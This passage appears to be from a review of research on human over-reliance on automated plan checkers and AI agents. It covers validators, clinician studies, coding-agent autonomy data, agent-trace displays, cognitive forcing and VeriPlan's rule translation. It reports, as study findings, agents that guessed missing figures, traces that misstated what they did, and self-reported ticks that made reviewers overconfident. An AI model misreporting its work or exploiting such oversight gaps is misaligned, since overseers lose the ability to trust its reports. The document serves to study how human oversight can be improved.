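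Lost vigilance does the most harm where people would have done well without the automated check, as Skitka's students did with the gauges. The participants who read the agent's plans had little accuracy to lose. They distrusted only 13% of the faulty plans, and even that figure overstates how many faults they found, because they distrusted just as many of the sound plans. A validator that caught only the overloaded step in the currency plan would have helped them, however carelessly they read the plans afterwards.

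The total number of missed errors can also fall while errors of some kinds get through more often. Outside the checker's coverage $s$ is zero, so any loss of vigilance there only adds to the errors missed. Suppose that 90 of 100 errors in degree plans concern prerequisites, all of which the validator catches, and the other 10 concern things missing from its model, such as a supervisor's leave. With the same catch rates as before, a student working alone would miss 18 prerequisite errors and 2 of the others. With the validator, the student would miss no prerequisite errors but 8 of the others.

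With the validator, the number of missed errors falls from 20 to 8. It is worth using unless an error outside its coverage does more than three times as much harm as one inside it. A difference that large is quite possible in a degree plan, because the registrar's office would probably notice a missing prerequisite in time to correct it but may have no reason to ask whether Professor Lee will be there for the defence.

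## Does expertise protect against over-reliance?

The students in Skitka's simulator and the online workers who read emissions tables were new to the work they were checking. But four out of ten airline pilots with years of experience also accepted a poor suggested route to San Antonio.

An expert can catch more faults than a novice and still over-rely more on an automated check. Suppose an expert finds 90% of the faults in a set of plans when working alone, and 60% of the same faults after an automated check has passed the plans. A novice finds 40% alone and 30% after the check. The expert still catches twice as many faults as the novice, but the expert's catch rate has dropped by 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for the novice. Expertise protects against over-reliance only if the expert's rate drops less than the novice's, so a study has to measure both experts and novices with and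 without the tool.

The effect of expertise also depends on what the person is an expert in. A registrar who has read degree plans for twenty years knows the task. A student who has used iPass every semester knows the tool, and may have learned that it doesn't check the timetable. A machine-learning researcher knows how AI systems tend to fail, but perhaps nothing about degree rules or iPass. These kinds of knowledge could have opposite effects. Knowing the task helps a person recognize a bad step, but long use of a tool that is nearly always right gives them a reason to stop checking its output.

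### Clinicians with one suggestion or a page of them

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied 18 clinicians. Four had finished medical school, and the rest were in their third or fourth year. They were asked to mark every medical concept in a patient's notes and give each one the right label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. This takes medical knowledge because, for example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

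In the first stage, the clinician marked a phrase and the software offered ten possible labels. The clinician could pick one or search the vocabulary. Five people worked without recommendations, six had the ordinary list, and seven had a list from which the researchers had removed the correct label in a quarter of the less obvious cases. The table shows how often clinicians searched further.

| Where the correct label was | Searched, with the ordinary list | Searched, with the weakened list |
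|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 17% | 17% |
| On neither list | 85% | 82% |
| On the ordinary list only | 15% | 73% |

The clinicians usually noticed when the list had no good answer. When neither list included the correct label, they did about as well as the people who had no recommendations. They did worse on the labels that the researchers had removed, annotating 53% of those phrases correctly, compared with 76% in the other two groups. Levy and colleagues think the clinicians had learned which labels the software normally found. When one of these was missing, some assumed that no such label existed, and others settled for a near match, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. If so, they made these errors because they relied on what they knew about the tool, which had failed where it was usually reliable.

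In the second stage, the software marked phrases and attached labels in the notes for all but three clinicians before they opened them. These pre-filled entries covered 76% of the annotations in the reference set, and 15% of the entries had the wrong label. The typical clinician with pre-filled notes accepted 17% of the wrong labels. Ten clinicians accepted "persistence", meaning mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. One group also received entries for phrases that needed no label, such as "sister", and kept a third of them.

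The larger effect was on what the clinicians added themselves. Clinicians with pre-filled notes annotated a median of 58% of the phrases that the software had left unmarked, compared with 74% for those without. Levy and colleagues also compared each clinician with their own first-stage results on similar phrases. Clinicians with pre-filled notes did 12% worse on average, while the three without them did 4% better, and the difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.01).

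None of the clinicians seems to have noticed. In the exit survey, all of them said that the pre-filled entries made it easier to annotate the rest. One reported double-checking for parts without annotations, although the share of such phrases this person annotated had fallen from 63% to 37%. RADAR's builders had hoped that a tool would free attention in this way, and the clinicians believed it had, but the measurements showed the opposite. The pre-filled entries still slightly raised the share of all concepts that clinicians annotated correctly, because the software marked some that people working alone tended to miss.

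The stage with a list of labels resembles validation in that the person acts first and the software responds. The stage with pre-filled notes resembles completion, since the software acts first and the person reviews the result. On this reading, the study supports the view that a ready-made answer does more harm than a response to the person's own work.

But the comparison is only approximate. A validator finds faults in steps, whereas the list of labels offers content and can't show that a phrase was not worth marking. The list works more like a completer that fills one gap at a time on request. Pre-filled notes, unlike a completed plan, still have gaps. Unmarked text next to marked text can look as if the software has cleared it, so the clinicians who passed over it made the omission errors one would expect from users of a validator. Annotations are also independent of each other, whereas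 a wrong step in a plan can make a later step impossible, which gives the planner another chance to notice the error.

Skill at the task did not clearly protect clinicians from over-reliance. The clinician who accepted the most wrong labels, 58% of them, had been more accurate than average in the first stage, and the one who accepted the fewest, 8%, had found fewer concepts than average. Levy and colleagues found no significant correlation between a clinician's earlier performance and the later drop in new annotations (0.25, p > 0.3). They conclude that susceptibility was independent of competence. That is too strong, because with only about 14 people receiving pre-filled notes, a correlation would have to exceed 0.5 to be significant, and the study could easily have missed a moderate protective effect. All the annotators had medical training, so the study also can't show how a layperson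 would have fared.

### Experience with routes and algorithms

Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (2022), studied a task closer to plan checking. Participants checked a simulated system's recommendations for where to send trucks in four delivery scenarios. The system's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. Participants appropriately trusted the less accurate versions less, but they also checked the recommendations less accurately whenever the system was imperfect. Those who reported more experience with path planning and AI algorithms were less accurate.

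Frame and colleagues suggest that people may have anchored on the system's wrong answer, starting from it and adjusting too little. If so, a person can know that a tool is poor and still rely on it too much, and calibrated trust would not be enough to prevent over-reliance. But there is a simpler explanation for part of the result. A person who approves everything makes no mistakes when every recommendation is correct, so scores would fall once there were errors to find, even if the recommendations had no influence on anyone's judgment. A group that planned the same deliveries without the system would help to distinguish between these explanations.

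The finding about experience is harder to explain away, but it relies on self-reports. Someone who claims to know a lot about algorithms may be an expert or may just be confident, and confident people may check less. Knowledge of routes and knowledge of AI could also have had different effects. The study's abstract gives the direction of the result but not its size or the number of participants, so the result is better treated as a reason to test the question again than as evidence that experts are worse.

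### Mars rover planners and the "plan all" button

*Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how experts used the MAPGEN program to plan each day's work for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Scientists requested more observations than a rover had the power or time to make. A human planner used MAPGEN to choose among the requests and fit them into a schedule that obeyed the safety rules. The planner then presented the plan at a meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticized it and decided whether to approve it.

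MAPGEN offered three levels of help. "Plan all" built a complete plan from everything in the queue. "Plan selected goals" added requests chosen by the planner to the existing plan, and "place selected goals" put a single activity as close as possible to a time the planner chose. The complete plans included nearly as many observations as possible, but the planners rarely asked for one. They usually built the plan a few requests at a time, even though this often led to a similar result.

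Bresina and colleagues give two reasons why planners added requests in small groups instead of having MAPGEN produce a complete plan. The complete plans had no structure that a planner could easily explain at the approval meeting, and they often did not account for preferences that nobody had written into the model. Adding requests in small groups let planners understand the plan and adjust it as it grew. RADAR's builders described MAPGEN as a program that planned while people advised it, but MAPGEN's users seem to have taken more control than that.

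MAPGEN enforced its rules in the background, so when a planner moved one activity, the program kept it within the permitted range and shifted others to fit. The planners seem to have accepted this constant checking but avoided having the program complete whole plans, as one would expect if completion is riskier than checking for an expert.

The program's developers described what they saw but did not count errors, so their account can't show that plans built in small groups had fewer faults. It also can't separate the effect of expertise from that of accountability, because the planners had to defend the plan in front of colleagues within hours, and a novice in the same position might also have avoided a plan they couldn't explain. The iPass students were mostly new to degree planning, but they also knew they would have to explain their plans, and they too reworked the completer's output.

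### How supervision changes with months of use

The rover planners kept a close hold on the plan, but users of coding agents loosen theirs with practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts figures on the change. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Newer users interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

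Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes the more sceptical view that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Some increase is almost inevitable, because users who no longer see approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop an action. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in with context or a correction in about three turns out of a hundred. Anthropic did not measure how many turns contained a mistake, so we can't tell whether that rate is vigilant or careless.

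The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published in February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Showing that experience changes people would require following the same users over time. New users in that period had to turn manual approval off, but auto mode has been the default since August, so a later rise in unsupervised sessions would be weaker evidence of trust.

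Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) defines expertise as knowledge of the task rather than occupation. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that script. A language model rated the user's expertise in about 400,000 sessions. In typical expert sessions, each instruction led to 12 actions by the agent, compared with five in novice sessions, so experts handed over more work at a time. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with an expert ended in success backed by firm evidence, compared with 4% of those with a novice. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

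These results suggest that experts can delegate more without losing control. But the expertise ratings were partly circular, because one of the signals the model used was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A person who accepted mistakes without comment would tend to look like a novice, whatever they knew. Anthropic also counted a user's explicit approval as evidence that a session had succeeded, so an expert who thanked the agent for code with a hidden fault could raise the success rate. The study shows that experts deal better with problems they notice, but it doesn't isolate over-reliance, which concerns the problems they miss.

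### Skills that fade when a tool does the work

Expertise can also decline. Bainbridge had argued that people lose skills they no longer practise, but the flight-planning experiments of the 1990s were too short to test this. Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, began with interviews in which pilots said they guard against faulty calculations by letting software work out the exact figures but estimating the answer themselves, so that they notice a wrong figure. The pilots thought novices were more likely to trust the output completely, even after typing in a wrong value.

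Volz then recruited 59 students with no flight-planning experience, 46 of whom completed all five sessions, held two weeks apart. In each session they calculated headings, speeds, distances, flight times and fuel, either by hand with a circular slide rule made for pilots or with an automated version of it on a tablet.

| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
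| Manual | slide rule | slide rule | slide rule | slide rule | slide rule |
| Alternating | slide rule | tablet | slide rule | tablet | slide rule |
| Automation | slide rule | tablet | tablet | tablet | slide rule |

The automation group therefore went eight weeks without using the slide rule. Its performance declined the most and its members reported the highest workload, while the manual group had the smallest decline and the lowest workload. The alternating group fell in between. Volz concludes that calculation and estimation skills had both degraded, and that working through the same problems on the tablet had not maintained them.

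The evidence is better for calculation than for estimation, because Volz scored the errors in students' calculated answers, while the idea that estimation is especially vulnerable comes from the interviews. The tablet never gave a wrong answer in the experiment, so the results can't show that students who had lost practice would also miss the tool's mistakes. These students had also used the slide rule only once before the break, and forgetting a method learned in one session is very different from losing a skill built up over years.

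Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 experienced pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. According to *Keeping Cognitive Skills Sharp*, an account of the study in Flying magazine, the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well despite long disuse. They had more difficulty with tasks such as navigating without a moving map and diagnosing system faults. Casner and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which trained pilots kept most of their well-learned hand-eye skills after four months without flying. Planning a route and checking a plan depend on the kind of thinking that seems to suffer more. An experienced adviser who reads only degree plans that a validator has passed might slowly lose the ability to find a missing prerequisite unaided.

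### What a decisive comparison would need

The evidence so far suggests that experts can often reject a bad suggestion when they examine it, but it gives little reason to think that expertise makes them keep looking for problems a tool doesn't flag. These conclusions are tentative because few studies have exposed novices and experts to the same tool errors. The flight-planning experiments tested professional pilots and dispatchers but no novices, and most "experienced" students in the iPass experiment had done no more than file one plan of study.

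A better test could compare academic advisers who have approved hundreds of degree plans with new students who have just learned the same written rules. Each person would check plans with known faults, and a random half of each group would have a validator that reports some of the faults and misses others. A careful student must be able to find the faults it misses, since the validator can't cause someone to miss a fault they would have missed alone. The set should also include some sound plans, a few of them wrongly flagged by the validator, so that a person who rejects every plan does not score well.

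The key comparison is between how much the validator lowers the advisers' catch rate on the faults it misses and how much it lowers the students'. Measuring the difference takes many more people than any of the studies of experts had. If each person judged one faulty plan, an experiment would need roughly 650 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference between the two drops. Having each person judge many plans would reduce that number and be more realistic.

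To study experience with the tool, the researchers could give some advisers and students several weeks of practice with a validator that was nearly always right, then test everyone on the same faults. Random assignment would avoid the problem in Anthropic's data, where people chose how much to use the agent. A short test on how such systems fail would measure knowledge of AI better than asking people to rate their own. If practice with the validator reduced advisers' vigilance as much as students', a university could not prevent over-reliance by giving the final check to its most experienced staff.

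## Do explanations and redesigned displays improve error detection?

A university that can't rely on experienced staff to catch what a validator misses could change the tool instead. The tool could explain its output, so that people notice faulty reasoning, or arrange the evidence so that they find the relevant part sooner. The iPass students rarely opened the explanations available to them, so their experiment is weak evidence about whether explanations work. In a later experiment, all participants saw the explanations.

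### Explanations that contain the verdict

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Each person judged two plans from each of four planners and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. One planner was a conventional solver that always produced correct plans, and the other three were versions of the language model GPT-4o that did so half the time.

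| Planner | What people saw before deciding | Correct judgments, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | the plan | 1.76 |
| Language model | the plan | 1.52 |
| Language model with explanation | the plan and an explanation | 1.76 |
| Language model with refinement | the plan, then a version revised from a step they chose | 1.38 |

Explanations raised the score for the language model's plans from 1.52 to 1.76 (p = 0.02), but they also told people whether the plan was correct. A typical one said that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved a certain ball. The researchers had produced the explanations by hand, so the verdicts were right, and a person who repeated them would have scored 2. People who judged plans without explanations learned the verdict only after deciding. The gain therefore shows the value of a correct verdict more than the value of an explanation, and VAL can supply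 the verdict on puzzles like these. To separate the two effects, one group would have to see only the verdict before deciding and another only the reasons.

Even when shown the answer, people went against it on about one plan in eight. Some may not have read the explanation closely, and others may not have believed it.

The difference between the solver and the plain language model was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and it is hard to interpret because someone who accepts every plan scores 2 with a solver that is always right and 1 with a model that is right half the time. If people accepted the model's correct plans as often as the solver's (88% of the time), they would have rejected about 64% of the wrong ones, which is respectable for a puzzle that a person can check move by move.

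The score fell from 1.52 to 1.38 when the plan could be refined, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.29) and may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that people expected the planner to correct itself and so read the revised plan less critically. Average trust was higher with refinement, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale after people saw the revised plan, compared with 3.85 for the plain language model after they learned the verdict. This difference wasn't significant either. If a larger study confirmed both results, they would be a concern, because the same model wrote the revision and could make the same mistakes.

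Explanations had no significant effect on trust, but the solver's record did. People rated the solver 5.68 before learning whether it was right and 6.27 after. Their trust was well calibrated, but they got feedback after every plan, while a student who submits a degree plan may not find out whether it is right for a year.

### Reading the record of an agent's work

An AI agent that works in a web browser leaves a long record of pages, clicks and reasons, often called a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces to find errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used an agent called Magentic-UI, which lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions.

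In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent had failed to find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the record listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the record.

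The participants found the record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three ways to summarize it. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A short text linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer required, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions behind the answer, such as that the family would bring no guests. The second study tested these summaries on finished tasks.

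| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Linked text | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with its own tasks, so the specification may have led partly because its tasks were easier. Participants' comments are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often defended it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The flowchart showed that overall process clearly but obscured individual mistakes, much as the national map did for pilots who had received a computed route.

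For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around the specification and linked every requirement and assumption to the matching place in the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

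| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display did not help people catch any more errors. Accuracy rose only because people stopped rejecting two correct answers.

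The change in confidence matters more. With the ordinary display, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so a cautious person could have rechecked the answers they doubted. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so their doubt no longer helped identify wrong answers.

These results are based on very small numbers. Of the study's 95% confidence intervals, only the one for confidence in wrongly accepted answers excludes zero, and only barely. The gain in speed could also be due to chance.

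The ticks may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers filled in the list by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. A person could mistake these ticks for independent checks when they only repeated the agent's claims.

### Evidence linked to the answer

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, tried to make checking more active. Their program picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's filters and searches applied and the relevant passages in red. If a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit and the agent searched in Highland Park, the user can see the wrong location, correct it on the page and read the new result.

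Fourteen people checked eight answers each, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary list of source links. Both versions included the agent's full record. Half of the answers were wrong, and people had to notice each error and submit the right answer.

| | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
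| Average time, when the person's answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People were significantly faster and more confident (p < 0.001 for both), and they also reported less effort. Overall accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but this increase was not significant (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, people gave two more correct answers out of 28.

Combining the wrong answers from this experiment and the third study of Magentic-UI gives a rough estimate of how the new displays affect error detection. People dealt correctly with 30 of 52 wrong answers using the ordinary displays and 32 of 52 using the new ones. If each judgment counts as a separate observation, the true effect could range from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 23. A useful improvement is still possible, but neither experiment was large enough to show one.

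Faster checking has some value even if the detection rate stays the same. A person can check about 21 answers an hour at 168 seconds each, or about 28 at the 130 seconds each takes with HANSEL. Someone with more answers than time to check them would catch more errors in total with HANSEL, unless the extra confidence led them to check fewer.

But people saved time partly by giving up a more independent check. With source links, they often repeated the agent's work in their own browser, and some started there without first studying what the agent had done. With HANSEL, nobody who answered correctly started that way, and half of the successful checks took place entirely within the program. Relying on HANSEL works well if the mistake is visible on a page that the agent used. The wrong answers in the experiment involved bad filters, a wrong location and a product that wasn't the cheapest, all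 of which can be visible on such pages. If the agent had never opened the page with the right answer, HANSEL would have had nothing useful to highlight. Its software also missed about 14% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant.

Zhang and colleagues observed this risk in their sessions. Some participants used the highlighted pages as a starting point, but others checked that the agent had taken the expected actions and accepted the answer without considering whether those actions were right.

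### Preventing errors and stopping them

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents as they worked on live websites. The study compared four arrangements, which differed in how much the person delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but these arrangements did less to help people stop a problematic action once it became visible.

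That result supports part of Anthropic's argument for directing attention to plans. Reviewing a plan may prevent errors by making the task clearer to the agent, even if the reviewer finds no fault in the plan. The result doesn't show that people who review plans become better at catching errors, since they may just have fewer to catch. He, Demartini and Gadiraju had found more consistent benefits from user involvement in execution, but with an older model that followed each step of a plan rigidly.

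According to the interviews and observations in the 2026 comparison, stepping in depended on both having a "stop" button and recognizing when human judgment was needed. An experiment with a coding agent suggests why people may miss those moments. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected output but failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Sometimes they had useful evidence and misread it. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

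These people were already making an effort, so a reminder to be careful would probably have done little for them. A student checking a degree plan could likewise run the validator three times and read every message without ever opening the timetable. Extra checking helps only if the person looks where the error is visible. A clearer display of the validator's output can't reveal an error that the validator has no information about.

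### Explaining the problem instead of the answer

The explanations so far describe what a plan or an agent did, but an explanation can also describe the planning problem itself. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, studied this kind of explanation for people who have more wishes than one plan can satisfy. For example, a parent may want to take a friend to the sports centre, a child to music school and a grandmother to the supermarket in one afternoon, when there is time for any two of these trips but not all three.

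Their tool finds every conflict of this kind in advance. Let $W$ be the set of wishes. A set $G \subseteq W$ is a minimal conflict if no plan within the budget satisfies all of $G$, but for every wish $g$ in $G$ some plan satisfies $G \setminus \{g\}$. When the user asks why the current plan leaves out a wish $p$, the tool looks for minimal conflicts made up of $p$ and wishes the plan already satisfies, and reports that adding $p$ would mean giving up at least one of the others. If $p$ is compatible with everything the user has insisted on, the tool shows that $p$ can be added.

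The researchers gave each wish a fixed number of points and paid a bonus for high-scoring plans. They tested the explanations on planning problems about a family's afternoon, package deliveries and a Mars rover. For each problem, 50 people could ask questions and 50 could not. On the family problem, those who could ask questions had significantly better plans throughout the half hour. On the delivery problem, their lead became significant after about 15 minutes. The rover problem had 102 minimal conflicts, compared with 25 and 37 for the other two. There, their early lead faded and the final difference was not significant (p = 0.88).

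The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of explanations because Eifler and colleagues excluded people who had access to them but asked no questions. Those people may have been less engaged in general, and the researchers could not exclude similar people from the other group.

This is good evidence that explanations can help people plan, but it doesn't show whether they help people catch errors, because the tool's plans were always valid and its answers were always correct. The explanations probably helped because, unlike those in iPass, they gave participants information that they could not easily work out themselves and could use in their next choice.

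The researchers asked people who had received no explanations what they would have liked to know, and about one answer in seven concerned the rules of the model, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. Answers to such questions could help people find errors. For example, a degree planner could show a student that its model contains no information about professors' leave, which would give the student a reason to write to Professor Lee. None of these experiments tested a display of what a checker leaves out.

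### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing changes the order of work instead of the content of the display. It makes people think before they can continue. In its simplest form, the person decides before seeing the machine's answer. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

For a plan validator, this would mean that the student lists the faults they can find before seeing the tool's verdict, so the verdict could not stop them from looking. In the earlier example of a person whose vigilance drops after a check that catches 90% of errors, searching first would cut the errors that get through from 8 in 100 to 2 in 100, if the person searched with their usual care and found the errors the check would miss as easily as any others. Searching first would also address Smith, McCoy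 and Layton's worry that an early suggestion shapes how a person sees the problem.

The drawback is that the person has to search every plan in full, so the tool saves them little work. A student who files one or two plans of study might accept that, but it would defeat the purpose of automated approval for an agent's routine commands. People may also search less carefully if they know that a check will follow, which would reduce the benefit.

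*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. However, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

Their own experiment tested a lighter kind of forcing on plans written by an AI system. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans had a planted fault: a wrong step in one, a missing necessary step in another and irrelevant steps in the third. Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, then rated them again after a stage that differed by group. In that stage, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. Another had to pick the most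 critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and the fourth only pressed "Proceed".

The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental workload. Asking both questions brought no further benefit and may have done harm. People nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful. The faults differed from task to task, so the experiment can't show which kinds of fault the questions help people notice. Lower over-reliance alone doesn't prove better judgment, since a person can achieve it by distrusting everything.

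The redesigned display for Magentic-UI also showed assumptions, but they had no measurable effect on error detection, possibly because the display listed them for people, while Ghosh and colleagues had people work them out or at least choose among several. This is only a guess, because the two experiments used different tasks and measures. The explanation would be easy to test directly by having one group read a list of a plan's assumptions and another group name them.

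### What the remedies changed

| Remedy | Detection of errors | Time or effort | Confidence or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a correct verdict | correct judgments rose from 76% to 88% | not reported | no significant change in trust |
| Chance to refine the plan | correct judgments fell from 76% to 69%, not significant | not reported | trust slightly higher, not significant |
| Redesigned record of an agent's work | no extra wrong answers caught | possibly faster | more confident, especially when wrong |
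| Evidence pages in HANSEL | slightly better, not significant | faster, with less effort | much more confident |
| Supervision based on a plan | fewer problems arose, with weaker gains in stopping them | not reported | trust varied with the situation |
| Explanation of conflicting wishes | not tested; better plans in two of three domains | not reported | slightly more satisfied |
| Questions about a plan's assumptions | less over-reliance | no added mental workload | people thought another question more helpful |

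Designers who ask users which tool works best could easily choose the wrong one. Users rated HANSEL 4.00 out of 5 for helping them identify problems and the source links 2.57, but they corrected only two more wrong answers with HANSEL than with the links. Users' confidence is no better a measure, because it rose in both display experiments without a clear improvement in error detection.

Stated trust is also a poor substitute for observing what people do. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) compared the two in 392 trials where people could reject an AI system's help, accept it subject to checking, or hand over the task completely. People expressed high trust in 217 trials but handed over the task in only 45 of those. A remedy that raises trust therefore need not lead to blind acceptance. But people who check can still miss errors.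 The people who judged Magentic-UI's answers had only to check them, and they still accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

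## Do the findings carry over to checkers built from language models?

A formal validator such as VAL and a language-model checker can look the same to the person using them, since both return a verdict and some reasons. But VAL's verdict follows from fixed definitions, apart from rare bugs, while a language-model checker may catch a mistake in one plan and miss the same mistake when it is worded differently in another. It can also give a fluent reason for a wrong verdict. If an AI agent wrote the plan, the checker may share the misunderstanding behind the error, and the agent may later depart from the plan the person approved.

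### A formal check with translated rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) is meant to let people check a plan formally without having to write formal rules. It uses GPT-4 to draft the plan and to turn the user's request into rules. A conventional model checker, which examines every state a system can reach, then tests the plan against those rules.

In one of their examples, a counsellor has to bring three relatives (here called Ana, Ben and Carl) from a waiting room to a counselling room. Hospital rules require the counsellor to escort them one at a time. Ben is in conflict with both the others, so the counsellor can't leave him alone with either.

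The counsellor types this in plain English. VeriPlan has GPT-4 draft a plan and, at the same time, fit each constraint into a template, write it as a formula and translate the formula back into a rule in plain English. The counsellor ticks the rules that look right, asks for new versions of the others, and sets a slider for how strictly each rule applies. VeriPlan then translates the plan into the model checker's language and runs the check. If the plan breaks a rule, VeriPlan reports which one to the counsellor and GPT-4, and GPT-4 tries again, up to three attempts in all.

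The model checker therefore compares a translated plan with translated rules. Suppose GPT-4 writes the rule about Ben so that it covers only the waiting room, where everyone starts. The table shows a plan of five journeys.

| Counsellor's journey | Left in the waiting room | Left in the counselling room | Rule as meant | Rule as translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes Ben across | Ana, Carl | nobody | kept | kept |
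| Returns alone | Ana, Carl | Ben | kept | kept |
| Takes Ana across | Carl | Ben | kept | kept |
| Returns alone | Carl | Ana, Ben | broken | kept |
| Takes Carl across | nobody | Ana, Ben | broken | kept |

The model checker correctly finds that the plan follows the translated rule, but the counsellor has left Ana and Ben alone together. A plan that follows the real rule has to bring Ben back to the waiting room for a while. One participant in the study said this step had never occurred to them.

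The counsellor can catch the mistake only in the English version of the rule. An attentive reader might notice the restriction if that version mentions the waiting room, but if it just repeats the original request, the counsellor has good reason to tick the box.

This mistranslation is invented, but one of VeriPlan's own templates has a similar gap. It turns a dinner party on Wednesday at six into a formula that amounts to

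$$G\,\big((\text{Wednesday} \wedge \text{6 pm}) \rightarrow F\,\text{dinner}\big),$$

where $G$ means "in every state" and $F$ means "now or at some later point". Dinner on Thursday satisfies this formula. Leaving out the $F$ would fix it.

The sliders create another way for a bad plan to pass. In the paper's walkthrough, the counsellor lowers one rule to 50% after several failed attempts, hoping to escort two people together. VeriPlan will now accept a plan that breaks this rule and will notify the counsellor. But it tests each plan against only a sample of the rules, and it picks rules with lower settings less often. If no notice appears, either the plan followed the rule or the model checker never tested it.

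Twelve people recruited from university mailing lists tried the program. Each worked on two of three scenarios. In each scenario, they used four systems in random order: the full program, a version without sliders, a version without the rule translator, and GPT-4 alone. They rated the full program above GPT-4 alone for performance (p = 0.001), usefulness (p = 0.026) and satisfaction (p = 0.010), but not for ease of use.

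These ratings show what people thought of the program. Lee and colleagues did not report how many plans were correct or how many errors people caught. By the last version of a scenario, participants had already worked on the same problem three times. A more useful result comes from the version without the rule translator, which five people gave up on after at most two attempts because its rules were wrong and they couldn't correct them. Mistranslation was therefore a practical problem, and people noticed at least some of it. Participants also described the model checker as a safety net that let them experiment, but relying on it this way is sensible only if the rules are right.

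### Judging a model that is usually right

VeriPlan's users checked rules about their own wishes, but people who oversee AI systems may have to judge answers in a field they don't know. Researchers call the search for reliable ways to do this scalable oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that tests of such methods often leave out a basic problem, reviewers' bias towards the system's answer. A real reviewer usually knows or can guess that answer, and also knows that the system is right most of the time. The reviewer therefore starts out believing the answer, and people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. In several earlier experiments, the AI argued for the wrong answer half the time, so reviewers had no reason to favour its side.

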